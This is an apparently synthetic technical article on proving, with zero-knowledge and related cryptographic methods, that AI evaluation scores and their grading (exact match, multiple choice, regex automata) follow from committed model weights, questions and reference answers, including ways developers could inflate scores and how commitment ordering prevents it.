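# Proving the grading of open-ended outputs in cryptographically verified evaluations

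## What a proved evaluation score contains, and when the grading must be proved

To evaluate an AI model, a tester gives it a fixed set of questions, a grading procedure turns each answer into a grade, and the grades add up to a score. Developers publish such scores for models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them) they keep secret, so outsiders cannot rerun the test and must trust the score. A proved evaluation score removes much of the need for trust because it comes with a cryptographic proof, a file that anyone can check with a computer and that nobody could feasibly produce unless the score followed from the model, the questions and the grading rule.

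Most research on cryptographic proofs of evaluations shows how a developer can prove that a particular secret model produced a particular output. A score also depends on how the outputs are graded. If the outputs are long explanations, for example, some procedure has to decide which are correct. A developer could prove that the model wrote every explanation, but grade them leniently and report a score that is too high. To prevent this, the proof must also cover the grading.

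Suppose a developer tests a secret model, the *candidate model*, on 1,000 questions. The model answers each in about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 4,000 bytes of text. The developer keeps the answers secret and publishes a single score based on these roughly one million tokens.

### From committed weights to a total score

The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that fixes data in advance without revealing it. Developers commonly make one with a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a fingerprint of a few dozen bytes. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. But hashing alone does not hide short data. If the secret is one of the letters A to D, a reader can hash all four and compare, so the developer adds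 a random string to the data before hashing.

The score then rests on four relations:

- **Weights:** $C_W = \mathrm{Com}(W)$, where $W$ stands for the weights and $C_W$ for the public commitment to them.
- **Outputs:** $y_i = F(W, x_i, r_i)$. The output $y_i$ is what the model $F$ computes from the weights, the question $x_i$ and a random seed $r_i$ that settles the model's chance choices between tokens.
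- **Grades:** $g_i = G(y_i, a_i)$. The *grader* $G$ compares the output with the *reference answer* $a_i$, the stored correct answer, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
- **Total:** $S = \sum_i g_i$, which in the example is a number between 0 and 1,000.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a proof system for language models, states the claim about outputs in exactly this form. A proof of inference covers the weights and the outputs, and proving the grading extends this to the grades and the total.

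The developer here is the *prover*, who produces the proof. The reader of the score, or an auditor working for the reader, is the *verifier*, who checks it. The prover works from a *witness*, the secret data that makes the relations true. In this example, the witness consists of the weights, the 1,000 outputs and, if they are also secret, the reference answers. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that the relations hold and reveals nothing else about the witness. Sable's proofs lack this property. They expose values computed from the model's internal numbers, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. At one proof per answer, twenty evaluations of this size would produce that many. Solberg therefore intends Sable for models with public weights.

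Many proof systems work on equations, so somebody has to write the whole computation as a *circuit*: additions and multiplications over a finite field, which in the simplest case means whole numbers modulo a large prime. For the total, two kinds of equation suffice:

$$g_i(1-g_i)=0 \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad\qquad S-\sum_i g_i=0.$$

The equations for the score require each grade to be 0 or 1 and the sum to be correct. On their own, they don't show that the model earned the score, because a prover who sets every grade to 1 satisfies them all and reports a perfect score. The score is meaningful only if further equations tie each grade to its output and each output to the committed weights. If a circuit lacks some of these, its proofs still pass every check, but they prove a weaker statement than the reader assumes.

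*Soundness* means that a prover cannot prove a false statement except with negligible probability. Solberg bounds the soundness error of Sable's interactive proof at $2^{-103}$, or about one in $10^{31}$. This guarantee covers the equations as written, but arithmetic modulo a prime can make them differ from the equations the designer meant. Numbers that grow past the prime wrap round to small ones, so a relation can hold in the field and fail for ordinary integers. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion. A total of 1,000 grades stays far below that, but a single sum of products inside a language model can reach half a billion, so Solberg has to supply bounds showing that no relation in the circuit wraps.

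The need for exact equations also changes which model the proof is about. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, and its results vary with the software routine, the number of requests in a batch and the order of additions, so there is no single correct output to prove. Sable and many other systems replace the model with an *integer version*, which does all its arithmetic in whole numbers. A proved score is strictly the score of that version, though it can be close to the original model's score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, Solberg found that the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals.

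### The first proved evaluations

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of proved evaluation for arbitrary machine-learning models. They considered two ways a provider might cheat: claiming a score that none of its models achieves, or earning the score with one model and then serving customers another. Their example of the second, based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, is a vendor that fine-tunes a model for safety, losing some performance, then reports the safety results but serves the version without the fine-tuning. A hash of the weights helps against both, since the same value appears in the proof of the score and in the proof of any later response that a customer challenges.

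The system converts a model into a circuit, runs the test as usual, saves the inputs and outputs, and proves them afterwards, on several machines at once if the developer has them. The proofs rely on public parameters from a ceremony in which many contributors each add secret randomness. Soundness therefore also requires that at least one contributor discarded theirs.

Proofs for small models were quick to generate, at 3.1 seconds each for a convolutional network of about 20,000 parameters. South and colleagues also ran nanoGPT, a language model, at only 0.25 million parameters. One inference proof took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219 GB proving key (the precomputed data that the prover holds in memory), although a verifier could check the proof in 2.69 seconds. A language model needs one such proof for every token it generates, so at that rate the million tokens of the example would take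 88 years on one machine. Provers have since handled models with tens to hundreds of billions of parameters. Solberg proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported about 110 tokens a second for a 400-billion-parameter model.

South and colleagues' analysis of how to package the proofs is less dated. They describe three ways a developer with an inference proof for every question can turn those proofs into a published result.

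In the simplest kind of proved score, the developer publishes a bundle containing all the proofs, with the outputs visible in them, and the key for checking them. Anyone can then verify the outputs, compare them with the reference answers and compute the accuracy or any other measure. For MNIST, a test on images of handwritten digits, the full bundle came to less than 100 MB. A provider may dislike the openness, because a rival can train a copycat model on the outputs and a critic can look for things the provider never meant to show. For readers of the score, that scrutiny is an argument for the bundle. The paper's example is facial recognition, where one overall accuracy figure can conceal much better performance on white and male faces.

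Plain aggregation adds a circuit that checks all the inference proofs and combines their outputs into one proof. The verifier then has only one proof to check, which is useful on a blockchain. But the outputs remain visible and the extra circuit can grow large, so the paper finds less reason to use plain aggregation for publishing a score.

Of these packagings, only a custom circuit puts the grading inside the proof. It checks every inference proof, confirms that the same weight hash appears in all of them, compares each hidden output with its reference answer, and reveals only the result, such as an accuracy figure or a confusion matrix (a table of which answers the model mistook for which). This takes more computation. Because the outputs stay hidden, outsiders cannot recompute the accuracy, so somebody has to audit the code that calculates it. Benchmarks with different answer formats or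 accuracy measures also need different circuits.

How much work the custom circuit takes depends on the format of the answer. On MMLU, the model can answer with a single token, the letter of its choice. Each question then needs one inference proof, whose output is that letter, and grading only requires checking whether two small numbers are equal. South and colleagues call this case straightforward.

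HumanEval is a benchmark in which the model writes a short Python program and a set of tests checks whether the program works. Grading it with a bundle poses no special problem. The developer publishes the proof of every token, and an inspector reads the program, confirms that the committed model wrote it, and runs it. The authors call keeping the program secret "much harder". Each of their proofs shows that the model produces a particular next token from a given sequence of tokens. When the tokens are hidden, a prover could splice together steps from different attempts, unless the circuit also checks that every step starts from exactly the tokens that the earlier steps produced. The circuit must then prove the program's execution, including any loops, function calls and errors the model wrote, and check what the program returned against the correct results.

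Newer provers have solved much of the token-order problem. A single Sable proof, for instance, covers an entire reply, including every generated token and the stopping rule. But no proof of inference covers running the code, deciding whether it passed, or deciding whether a 1,000-token explanation is right.

### When the grading needs a proof

A developer should first check whether the outputs and the reference answers can be published. If both can, anyone can regrade the test, so a proof of the grading adds nothing. The inference proofs still matter because they tie the outputs to the committed weights. A developer who can publish both probably should, since readers can then also apply a stricter grading rule than the developer's or break the score down by topic. In the example, the outputs amount to four megabytes of text, which costs almost nothing to post.

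Some outputs cannot be published. If a model does well on a test of whether it can help someone make a pathogen, it produces text that nobody should post. Outputs can also serve as training data for a competitor. A public test set also becomes less useful over time, because later models may train on it. South and colleagues concede that a provider could overfit a model to a benchmark, serve exactly that model, and pass every cryptographic check even though the model is bad at everything else. Keeping the test private is one defence against such overfitting.

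| Outputs | Reference answers | What a reader needs in order to believe the grades |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Nothing further: the reader regrades |
| Secret | Public | A grading proof from the developer, who holds the outputs |
| Public | Secret | A grading proof from the owner of the test, who needs no access to the weights |
| Secret | Secret | A grading proof from a party that holds both, or a grader whom the reader trusts |

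Keeping both the outputs and the reference answers secret is difficult when the developer and the owner of the test are different organisations. A prover ordinarily needs the whole witness, so one organisation has to show its secrets to the other. The owner can hand over the reference answers after the developer has committed to the outputs. The developer then cannot change the outputs to match the answers, but the owner cannot reuse those questions to test that developer.

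A score on a hidden test is also hard for the public to interpret. South and colleagues describe results on a private benchmark as "information-free in a vacuum". Their partial remedy is to publish a hash of the test set, so that readers can compare two models on the same hidden questions or follow one developer's models over time. The test's owner can also prove separate facts about the questions against the same hash.

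Instead of proving the grading, a developer can entrust it to an auditor who reads the outputs, or to a chip that signs a statement of which code it ran. These options cost less than a proof but require a different kind of trust. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that hardware attestation moves the trust to the chip's vendor, and that a receipt the provider signs is only the word of the party under suspicion.

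When the grading needs a proof, the method depends on the kind of grader. Text matching, which looks for a letter, number or pattern in the output, can go directly into a circuit. Unit tests, which run a program written by the candidate model, need a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that an ordinary compiled program ran correctly. For essays and explanations that no fixed rule can grade, the grader is a second language model, the *judge*. The prover also commits to the judge's weights, and proves the judge's *verdict* on each output the same way it proves the output.

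## Writing the statement: what to commit to before the model runs

A proof is sound only for the statement it proves, so the developer and the reader first need to agree on that statement in full. It extends the four relations for weights, outputs, grades and total with a commitment $C_A$ to the reference answers. A proved score of $S$ on $N$ questions then claims that there exist weights $W$, outputs $y_1,\dots,y_N$, reference answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and random strings $\rho_W,\rho_A$ such that

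$$C_W=\mathrm{Com}(W;\rho_W), \qquad C_A=\mathrm{Com}(a_1,\dots,a_N;\rho_A),$$

$$y_i=F(W,x_i,r_i), \quad g_i=G(y_i,a_i)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,N, \qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i .$$

The verifier sees the two commitments, the questions $x_i$, the seeds $r_i$, the procedures $F$ and $G$, and the numbers $N$ and $S$. Everything listed after "there exist" is part of the witness and stays secret. If the questions are secret too, they become part of the witness, and the verifier sees a third commitment in their place.

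"There exist" is a weak condition, because the prover may use any values that satisfy the equations. Without $C_A$, for instance, a prover could copy each output into its own reference answer. Every comparison would succeed, and the developer would hold a valid proof of a perfect score. Every other symbol allows some form of cheating if nothing ties it down:

| Symbol | Meaning | What a prover can do if nothing fixes it |
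|---|---|---|
| $W$ | Weights | Earn the score with one model and serve another |
| $F$ | Architecture, integer version, decoding settings, output limit | Try many settings and report the best |
| $x_i$ | Questions | Substitute easier ones |
| $r_i$ | Seeds | Rerun a question until an answer passes |
| $y_i$ | Outputs | Grade text that the model never wrote |
| $a_i$ | Reference answers | Copy the outputs into them |
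| $G$ | Grader: code, rubric, judge weights | Choose a lenient one after reading the outputs |
| $N$ | Number of questions | Leave out failures |

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simpler version for public tests. The test set, the commitment to the weights and a performance threshold are all public inputs, and the circuit computes the metric and compares it with the threshold. The reference answers need no commitment because the verifier already has them.

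*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) requires the model's digest to be *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly open it to two different models. The random strings $\rho_W$ and $\rho_A$ keep the committed data hidden. If a test's owner commits to each reference answer separately, they should use a new random string for each one. With a shared string, all the questions whose answer is B would have the same commitment, and anyone could sort the questions into four groups by answer.

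A commitment fixes a grader but is not evidence that it grades well, since a developer could commit to a secret grader that passes everything. The grader's code, the rubric, the decoding settings, the output limit and the scoring rule should therefore be public from the start. If the rubric would reveal the answers, its owner can keep it private and commit to it along with the reference answers. If the grader is a judge model, the developer fixes its weights and prompt.

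### The weights come before the questions

A developer could commit to every value in the table and still report a worthless score if it knew the questions during training. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this mainly with decision trees, which classify a case by a series of simple splits. In the paper's attack, a cheating provider saw the audit set, usually 1,000 cases, before committing to a model. It built a training set from those cases with correct labels, added slightly altered copies with wrong labels, and then ran an honest training algorithm.

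In one attack, the model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh cases from the same source. Even a proof of correct training would not expose this, because the fraud is in the data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data don't expose it either, since the provider can add copies of the audit cases until the two sets look alike. Luck and colleagues have only preliminary results for neural networks, but a developer of a language model hardly needs their method, because it can fine-tune on the 1,000 questions.

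Of nine published certification schemes that they reviewed, six were at least partly vulnerable. Several of these papers never specify when the provider sees the test data, or suggest using public datasets. Luck and colleagues' remedy is a fixed order that they call commit-sample-prove: the provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws $n$ random test cases, and the provider proves the result on them. With this order, the score also supports a claim about questions outside the test. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$ and accepts any model whose measured error is at most $t+\delta$. The probability of accepting a model whose true error exceeds $t+2\delta$ is then at most

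$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

Luck and colleagues get this below 0.001 with 10,000 cases at $\delta=0.02$, or 40,000 at $\delta=0.01$. With the 1,000 questions in the running example, $\delta$ has to be about 0.063, so a proved score of 600 supports a true pass rate of at least about 54%. This assumes that the questions are independent random draws from the kind of question the reader cares about, which is rarely true of a hand-written benchmark.

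Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the same order to language models. Their protocol has two parties, a trainer who holds the secret weights and an auditor, and runs as follows:

1. The auditor fixes the objective, which is the number to be computed from the model's behaviour, and the range of values that will count as acceptable.
2. The trainer compiles the architecture and the objective into a circuit, and commits to the weights.
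3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model, commits to its internal values, and proves layer by layer that the committed weights give the claimed number on those sequences.

The trainer cannot tune the weights to the sequences because step 2 comes before step 3, and since step 1 comes first, the auditor cannot change the objective after seeing a result. The sequences are a public input, so the auditor checks the proof against its own copy and the trainer cannot substitute others. Liang and colleagues estimate about 127 bits of security, so a false result would be accepted with probability of about $2^{-127}$.

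Their objective is usually the model's loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to the correct next tokens. Computing it takes only one pass over an existing text. In the running example, the model also has to generate answers, and a grader has to read them. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 512 tokens, but they got these figures by adding up separate timings of the model's operations on synthetic data, not by timing a complete audit.

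The test's owner should also have to commit before the model runs, since they might otherwise swap in harder questions or alter a reference answer to spoil a rival's score. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) presents an early protocol in which both sides commit. The provider publishes a hash of its weights, and the customer publishes a hash of the test set. The customer reveals the test only after both hashes are published. The provider could still quit after seeing questions it expects to fail, so the protocol requires both sides to put money in escrow and the provider to post a further stake for each model. The amounts are set so that quitting costs more than finishing. Without a rule like this, a developer could evaluate ten models and publish only the best proof. A public log of every evaluation begun would at least let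 readers count how many went unpublished.

For the running example, the full order is:

1. The parties publish the grader, rubric, decoding settings, output limit and scoring rule, along with $N$ and the rule for excluding faulty questions.
2. The developer commits to the weights and freezes the circuit for the integer version.
3. The owner commits to the questions and reference answers. This can also happen before step 2, since the commitments reveal nothing.
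4. The owner reveals the questions, and a public random value fixes the seeds.
5. The developer runs the model and commits to the 1,000 outputs.
6. The outputs and reference answers are brought together for grading.

The commitment to the outputs in step 5 is useful when one proof covers the inference and another the grading, because it ties both proofs to the same outputs. It doesn't limit the developer's choices any further, since an integer model with fixed weights, questions and seeds has only one possible set of outputs.

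With a public benchmark, the developer has had the questions all along, so no order of commitments can keep them out of training.

### From tokens to a denominator

An ordinary evaluation script implicitly performs several small steps between the model's last token and the final score. A proved evaluation needs an explicit rule for each step, because a prover may exploit any choice that the statement leaves open.

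**Tokens to bytes.** A proof of inference yields token numbers, but most graders read text. The tokenizer's vocabulary is a table that gives the bytes for each token number. The statement must fix this table, or a prover can supply one that turns a wrong answer into a right one. The grader should work on the joined bytes, because a model can write "42" as one token or as two. Decoding tokens one at a time can also break characters. "é" takes two bytes in UTF-8, and if they are in different tokens, the software may print two error symbols instead. The statement must also specify which part of the output to grade. Otherwise, if a model considers three candidate answers in its reasoning, a prover could pick the passage that contains the right one.

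**Truncated outputs.** Suppose the reference answer is 12 and a model writes "The answer is 12. No, that ignores friction, so it is 14." A developer could gain a point by cutting the text after the first sentence. The proof must therefore show that the output ended either with the model's end marker or at the agreed length limit. An output that reaches the limit before giving an answer should normally fail, so the choice of limit can considerably change the score of a model that reasons at length.

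**Empty outputs and refusals.** The grader must return a grade for every possible string, including the empty one. A safety test that passes any answer free of dangerous instructions will pass a model that writes nothing. The grader also needs a rule for refusals, which count as failures on a mathematics test and as successes on a test of whether the model declines harmful requests. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a refusal lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the capability.

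A software error may leave a developer without a valid output for some question. The safest rule counts a missing item against the developer. On a mathematics test, the rule marks the item as failed. On a test of dangerous capabilities, where the developer wants a low score, it treats the model as having succeeded.

Without such a rule, the developer can drop items and change the denominator. Suppose the model passes 600 of the 1,000 questions, a score of 60%. If the developer omits 50 of the failures as "technical errors", the score rises to 600/950, or 63.2%, and every inference proof and grade behind it can still be valid. If the developer omits all 400 failures, the score is 100%. Fixing the denominator at 1,000 is not enough, because the developer could replace the 50 failures with second copies of questions the model passed and report 650/1,000. The circuit must treat $N$ as a constant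 and use each position in the committed list of questions exactly once.

Ordinary evaluations often change the denominator. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must write fixes for 500 real software problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, GPT-5 was evaluated on 477 of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, though later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch itself leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its systems, for example because their tests need network access. If a model would have failed all 23 tasks missing from the GPT-5 evaluation, leaving them out multiplies its score by 500/477, an increase of nearly 5%.

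Many exclusions are reasonable. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test so strict that it rejected working solutions. The audit covered only tasks of this kind, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The selection also shows how a developer who looks for faulty questions after the run will naturally look among its model's failures, where excluding a question raises the score.

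The parties can avoid this bias by agreeing on an exclusion rule that does not use the candidate model's output. For example, they might drop a coding task if its reference solution fails the task's tests on the machine that will do the grading. The owner can apply the rule before the model runs, publish the list of dropped tasks, and fix $N$ as the number that remain.

### When two organisations hold the secrets

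In the running example, the developer holds the outputs, and a separate test owner may hold the reference answers. An ordinary prover needs both, and each workaround exposes different information.

The handover described earlier takes the fewest resources. The owner reveals the reference answers after step 5, and the developer proves the grading alone. Luck and colleagues conclude that audits are unlikely to be secure if they reuse test data that the provider has largely learned, so the owner needs new questions for the next round.

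The developer can instead send its outputs to the owner, who proves the grades. This hides the reference answers from the developer, though not the questions, but it lets the owner read a million tokens that the developer wanted to keep secret. It also requires two proofs, one from the developer about inference and one from the owner about grading. A verifier who checked them separately could not tell whether they concern the same hidden outputs. Both proofs must therefore refer to the same output commitments, a method cryptographers call *commit-and-prove*.

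#### Proving jointly

The two organisations can also produce a proof together without showing each other their secrets. *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Ozdemir and Boneh, 2022) does this with *multi-party computation*, a set of techniques for computing on data that no single party can see. In the simplest version, each secret number is split into two random-looking shares that add up to it modulo a prime. The developer holds one share and the owner holds the other. To add two secret numbers, each side adds its own shares, but to multiply them, the two sides have to exchange messages.

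Generating a proof is typically thousands of times slower than checking the relation directly, and multi-party computation adds a similar slowdown, so naively combining them would be millions of times slower. Ozdemir and Boneh avoid most of this because the heaviest work in several proof systems is computing sums whose multipliers are all public, which each party can do on its own shares without sending any messages. Over a fast connection of 3 gigabits per second, joint proving took about as long as ordinary proving if most parties were honest, and about twice as long if all but one might cheat. A developer and an owner who distrust each other need the slower version, because two parties cannot have an honest majority if either one might cheat. Ozdemir and Boneh estimate that a proof with about a million constraints costs 3 cents when two parties produce it jointly, compared with half a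 cent for an ordinary proof. On slow connections, joint proving falls further behind ordinary proving because exchanging data takes up most of the time.

Sharing out an entire language model in this way would take a great deal of computing resources, but only the grading involves both parties' secrets. The developer could therefore prove the inference alone, and then prove the grading jointly with the owner against the same commitments to the outputs. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (Alghazwi, Bontekoe and colleagues, 2024) makes this possible by combining joint proving with commit-and-prove, so that parties can link a proof made by one of them to another made by several. In a realistic application, its protocols had 18 to 55 times lower latency than Ozdemir and Boneh's construction and used 0.2% of the communication, partly because they do not need to open commitments inside the jointly proved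 circuit. But the two proofs must use compatible commitments. The paper's commitments are based on elliptic curves, so an inference prover that works over a small prime, as Sable does, would need a further proof to connect the two.

Ozdemir and Boneh's joint proving method suits some graders better than others because it handles fixed circuits, but not programs that branch on secret data or look up secret memory locations. It can support a grader that compares a letter or a short string, but running a model's code against hidden unit tests would require someone to first translate the whole execution into a circuit. A judge with billions of parameters could be written as a circuit, but the parties would have to run and prove it on shared data. *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) continues this line of work with a system that distributes all of the proof generation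 across the participants and resists malicious ones.

Joint proofs also leak a little information about the parties' secrets. Ozdemir and Boneh point out that a party can choose its own input freely and learn something about the other's secret from whether the proof succeeds. In their example, the relation checks whether two secrets start with the same bit, so one party learns the other's first bit. Grading a multiple-choice question carries a similar risk, since a developer who could enter "B" as its output and see the grade would learn whether B is correct. The earlier commitments prevent this because the developer can enter only what its model wrote. Either party can also abort, and a developer who learns of a poor total before the proof is complete may do so. The parties should therefore agree in advance to report aborted runs.

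#### Using a third party

The developer and owner can also give their secrets to an auditor, which sees everything and grades the outputs. If the auditor also publishes a grading proof, readers do not have to trust its grades, and the developer and owner only have to trust it to keep their secrets. Trusted hardware can take the auditor's place, as in the private-benchmarking system TRUCE. Ozdemir and Boneh suggest dividing the role among a few servers that each receive only shares of the data, so the secrets stay hidden unless enough servers collude.

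All of these options let the developer see the questions. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng et al., 2022), a system for testing image classifiers, is designed to hide even those. The tester encrypts the test images with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, and the developer runs the model on the encrypted images. This is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal computation, which makes it impractical for generating a million tokens with a large language model. To reduce the slowdown, *pvCNN* encrypts the data only for the first part of the network and lets an outside server run the rest on unencrypted intermediate values. An attacker might reconstruct the test images from those values, so Weng and colleagues train the network to make this harder.

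| Method | Who learns what | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Owner reveals reference answers | Developer learns all the answers | The test is used up for that developer |
| Developer reveals outputs | Owner reads every output | Outputs may be hazardous or useful to a rival |
| Joint proof | Neither learns more than the result implies | Hard to apply to code execution and large judges |
| Third party | Third party sees both sets of secrets | Both sides must trust it with them |
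| Encrypted questions | Developer never sees the test | Far too slow for large language models |

### What the published result gives away

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness, but the result is public, and readers can draw conclusions from it. A total between 0 and 1,000 carries at most 10 bits of information. A list of all 1,000 grades can carry up to 1,000 bits, and on some tests it reveals most of the hidden answers.

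Suppose the questions are multiple-choice with four options, the reference answers are public, and the developer wants to hide the outputs. If the proof reveals per-item grades, a reader can infer the model's exact choice from each pass, and each fail rules out one option. If the reference answers are secret instead, the developer can learn a correct answer from each pass, because it knows its own outputs. This removes much of the protection that a joint proof provides. Per-item grades are safer for long explanations, because many different texts could meet the grader's standard.

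A single total usually reveals little about any one question, though a perfect score on a multiple-choice test reveals every answer. Repeated evaluations reveal more, because a developer could submit two models whose answers differ on only one question and see whether the total changes. If the correct options are random, 1,000 four-option answers contain 2,000 bits of information, so recovering all of them from totals alone would take at least 201 evaluations. A developer can raise its score with far fewer, since it does not need every answer. The owner can limit the number of submissions and avoid publishing scores for small categories, since the score for a one-question category is the grade for that question.

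The parties can reveal still less by proving only that the score reached a threshold, as in the survey's version of the statement. Each evaluation then reveals at most one bit, but readers can no longer rank two models that both pass.

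## Proving exact-match, multiple-choice and pattern-matching grades

Suppose the reference answer to one of the 1,000 questions is B, and the candidate model's output ends with "ANSWER:  b". A text-matching grader usually turns this into a grade in four steps:

1. Normalise the text, so that differences in case, spacing or character encoding don't matter.
2. Extract the final answer, here the letter b.
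3. Compare it with the reference answer.
4. Output the grade as one bit.

An ordinary script does this in a few lines, but a circuit has to do it without leaving the prover any choice. This is hardest in the extraction step, because a 4,000-byte output may contain several strings that look like a final answer. Single-token answers, as on MMLU, need only the last two steps.

### Comparing two strings

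Let $u$ be the model's answer and $v$ the reference answer, each stored as one field element. Coglio, McCarthy and Smith (2023), in *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits*, give two equations that set a bit $w$ to 1 if the values are equal and to 0 if they differ:

$$(u-v)\,s = 1-w, \qquad (u-v)\,w = 0.$$

The prover picks the helper value $s$. If $u=v$, the first equation becomes $0=1-w$, so $w$ must be 1. If $u\neq v$, the second equation forces $w=0$, and the prover satisfies the first equation by setting $s=1/(u-v)$.

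The circuit needs both equations. Without the second, a prover with a wrong answer can choose $s=0$ and $w=1$ and claim a pass. Without the first, a prover can choose $w=0$ for a correct answer and claim a fail. Coglio and colleagues call a circuit *sound* if every solution of its equations meets the specification, and *complete* if everything that meets the specification is a solution. They found two bugs when they checked an existing library of circuits against these definitions.

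A field with a prime of about 250 bits can hold 31 bytes in one element, enough for most short answers. Sable's prime of about 2.1 billion leaves room for only three. A longer answer takes several elements, and the circuit can test each pair and multiply the resulting bits. It can also reduce each string to a single fingerprint. Starting from $h_0=1$, it computes

$$h_{i+1}=h_i\,r+b_i$$

for each byte $b_i$, where $r$ is a random field element that the prover learns only after committing to the strings. Two different strings of at most $n$ bytes have the same fingerprint for at most $n$ values of $r$. For a 40-byte answer and a prime of 2.1 billion, the chance of a false match is about one in 50 million. That is too weak against a prover who can try many times, so systems with small primes draw $r$ from a larger extension of the field. A circuit can instead hash both strings and compare the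 hashes, but each hash typically takes hundreds of equations.

For numerical answers, the grader may want to accept 12, 12.0 and 012 as the same. It can convert the digits to values and compare those, and it can compare fractions without dividing, since $a/b=c/d$ exactly when $ad=bc$. However, a model that writes "0/0" passes every question unless the circuit rejects zero denominators. A model that writes the reference answer plus the prime also passes, because the circuit's arithmetic is modulo the prime. To prevent this with Sable's prime, the circuit would have to limit whole numbers to nine digits and each part of a fraction to four.

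If an answer has several acceptable forms, such as "1/2" and "one half", the owner can commit to all of them as $v_1,\dots,v_k$. The circuit computes $z=(u-v_1)(u-v_2)\cdots(u-v_k)$ and applies the equality test to $z$ and 0, since $z$ is zero exactly when $u$ equals one of the forms.

### Normalising the text

Changing case takes one lookup per byte, in a fixed table of 256 rows that gives the lower-case version of each byte. Deleting spaces is more awkward because every later byte moves, while the equations of a circuit refer to fixed positions. The fingerprint offers a way round this. The table can also give each byte a flag $k_i$, which is 0 for a space and 1 for anything else, and the circuit leaves the fingerprint unchanged when the flag is 0:

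$$h_{i+1}=h_i+k_i\,(h_i\,r+b_i-h_i).$$

The result is the fingerprint of the text without its spaces, and nobody has to write out the shortened text.

Unicode also complicates matching, because equivalent answers can have different bytes. "é" can be a single two-byte character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent, which together take three bytes. A model may write "−5" with a proper minus sign, which takes three bytes, while the reference answer has a one-byte hyphen. Full Unicode normalisation needs large tables that change between versions of the standard, so the parties would have to specify a version. It is simpler to agree on a short list of substitutions, or to write the variants into the pattern that extracts the answer. Proving a general rewriting step is still uncommon. *Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for proving that hidden text matches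 a pattern, lists search-and-replace as future work.

### One state transition per byte

Graders commonly extract an answer with a *regular expression*, a pattern such as `Answer: [A-D]`, where `[A-D]` matches any one letter from A to D. Software can turn such a pattern into a *finite automaton*, a machine that reads text one byte at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. In a *deterministic* automaton, the current state and the next byte determine a single next state.

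An automaton that searches for the fixed phrase "Answer: B" needs ten states, numbered 0 to 9. The number records how many characters of the phrase the automaton has just matched. If the next byte continues the phrase, the state goes up by one. Otherwise, a capital A leads to state 1 and any other byte to state 0. State 9 means that the phrase has appeared, and the automaton then stays there. On the text "An Answer: B" it runs as follows:

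| Character | A | n | space | A | n | s | w | e | r | : | space | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte | 65 | 110 | 32 | 65 | 110 | 115 | 119 | 101 | 114 | 58 | 32 | 66 |
| State before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| State after | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The word "An" matches the first two characters of the phrase, and the space after it sends the automaton back to state 0.

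The prover runs the automaton outside the circuit and supplies the states as part of the witness. The circuit checks that the run starts in state 0, that each step starts in the state where the previous one ended, and that the run ends in state 9. It also looks up each step's old state, byte and new state in a public table of valid transitions. The automaton for "Answer: B" has ten states, each with one transition for each of the 256 possible bytes, so its table has 2,560 rows.

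Londhe, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, pack each triple into one number before looking it up:

$$\text{key}=s+257\,b+257^2\,s'.$$

The last step above has $s=8$, $b=66$ and $s'=9$, so its key is 611,411. If a state number reached 257, two different triples could share a key, so a larger automaton needs a larger base.

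In the proof system Londhe and colleagues used for lookups, each lookup takes about 14.5 gates (a gate is one equation), however large the table is. Without lookups, the circuit has to compare every byte with every possible transition. They built both kinds of circuit for a pattern that extracts an email address, using a table with 1,062 entries for the lookups. The version with lookups had 65,275 gates and took 0.55 seconds to prove, compared with 779,101 constraints and 8.5 seconds for the version without them. Part of the difference comes from the two versions using different proof systems.

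### The cost of four million transitions

The 1,000 outputs contain about 4 million bytes, so the grader makes about 4 million transitions, which require about 58 million gates at 14.5 gates each. Londhe and colleagues' largest email circuit had about 592,000 gates and took 15 seconds to prove on a laptop. At the same rate, proving the grading would take around 25 minutes. Proving the inference would take much longer: 6.3 hours for a million tokens, at the speed Solberg reported for a 32-billion-parameter model.

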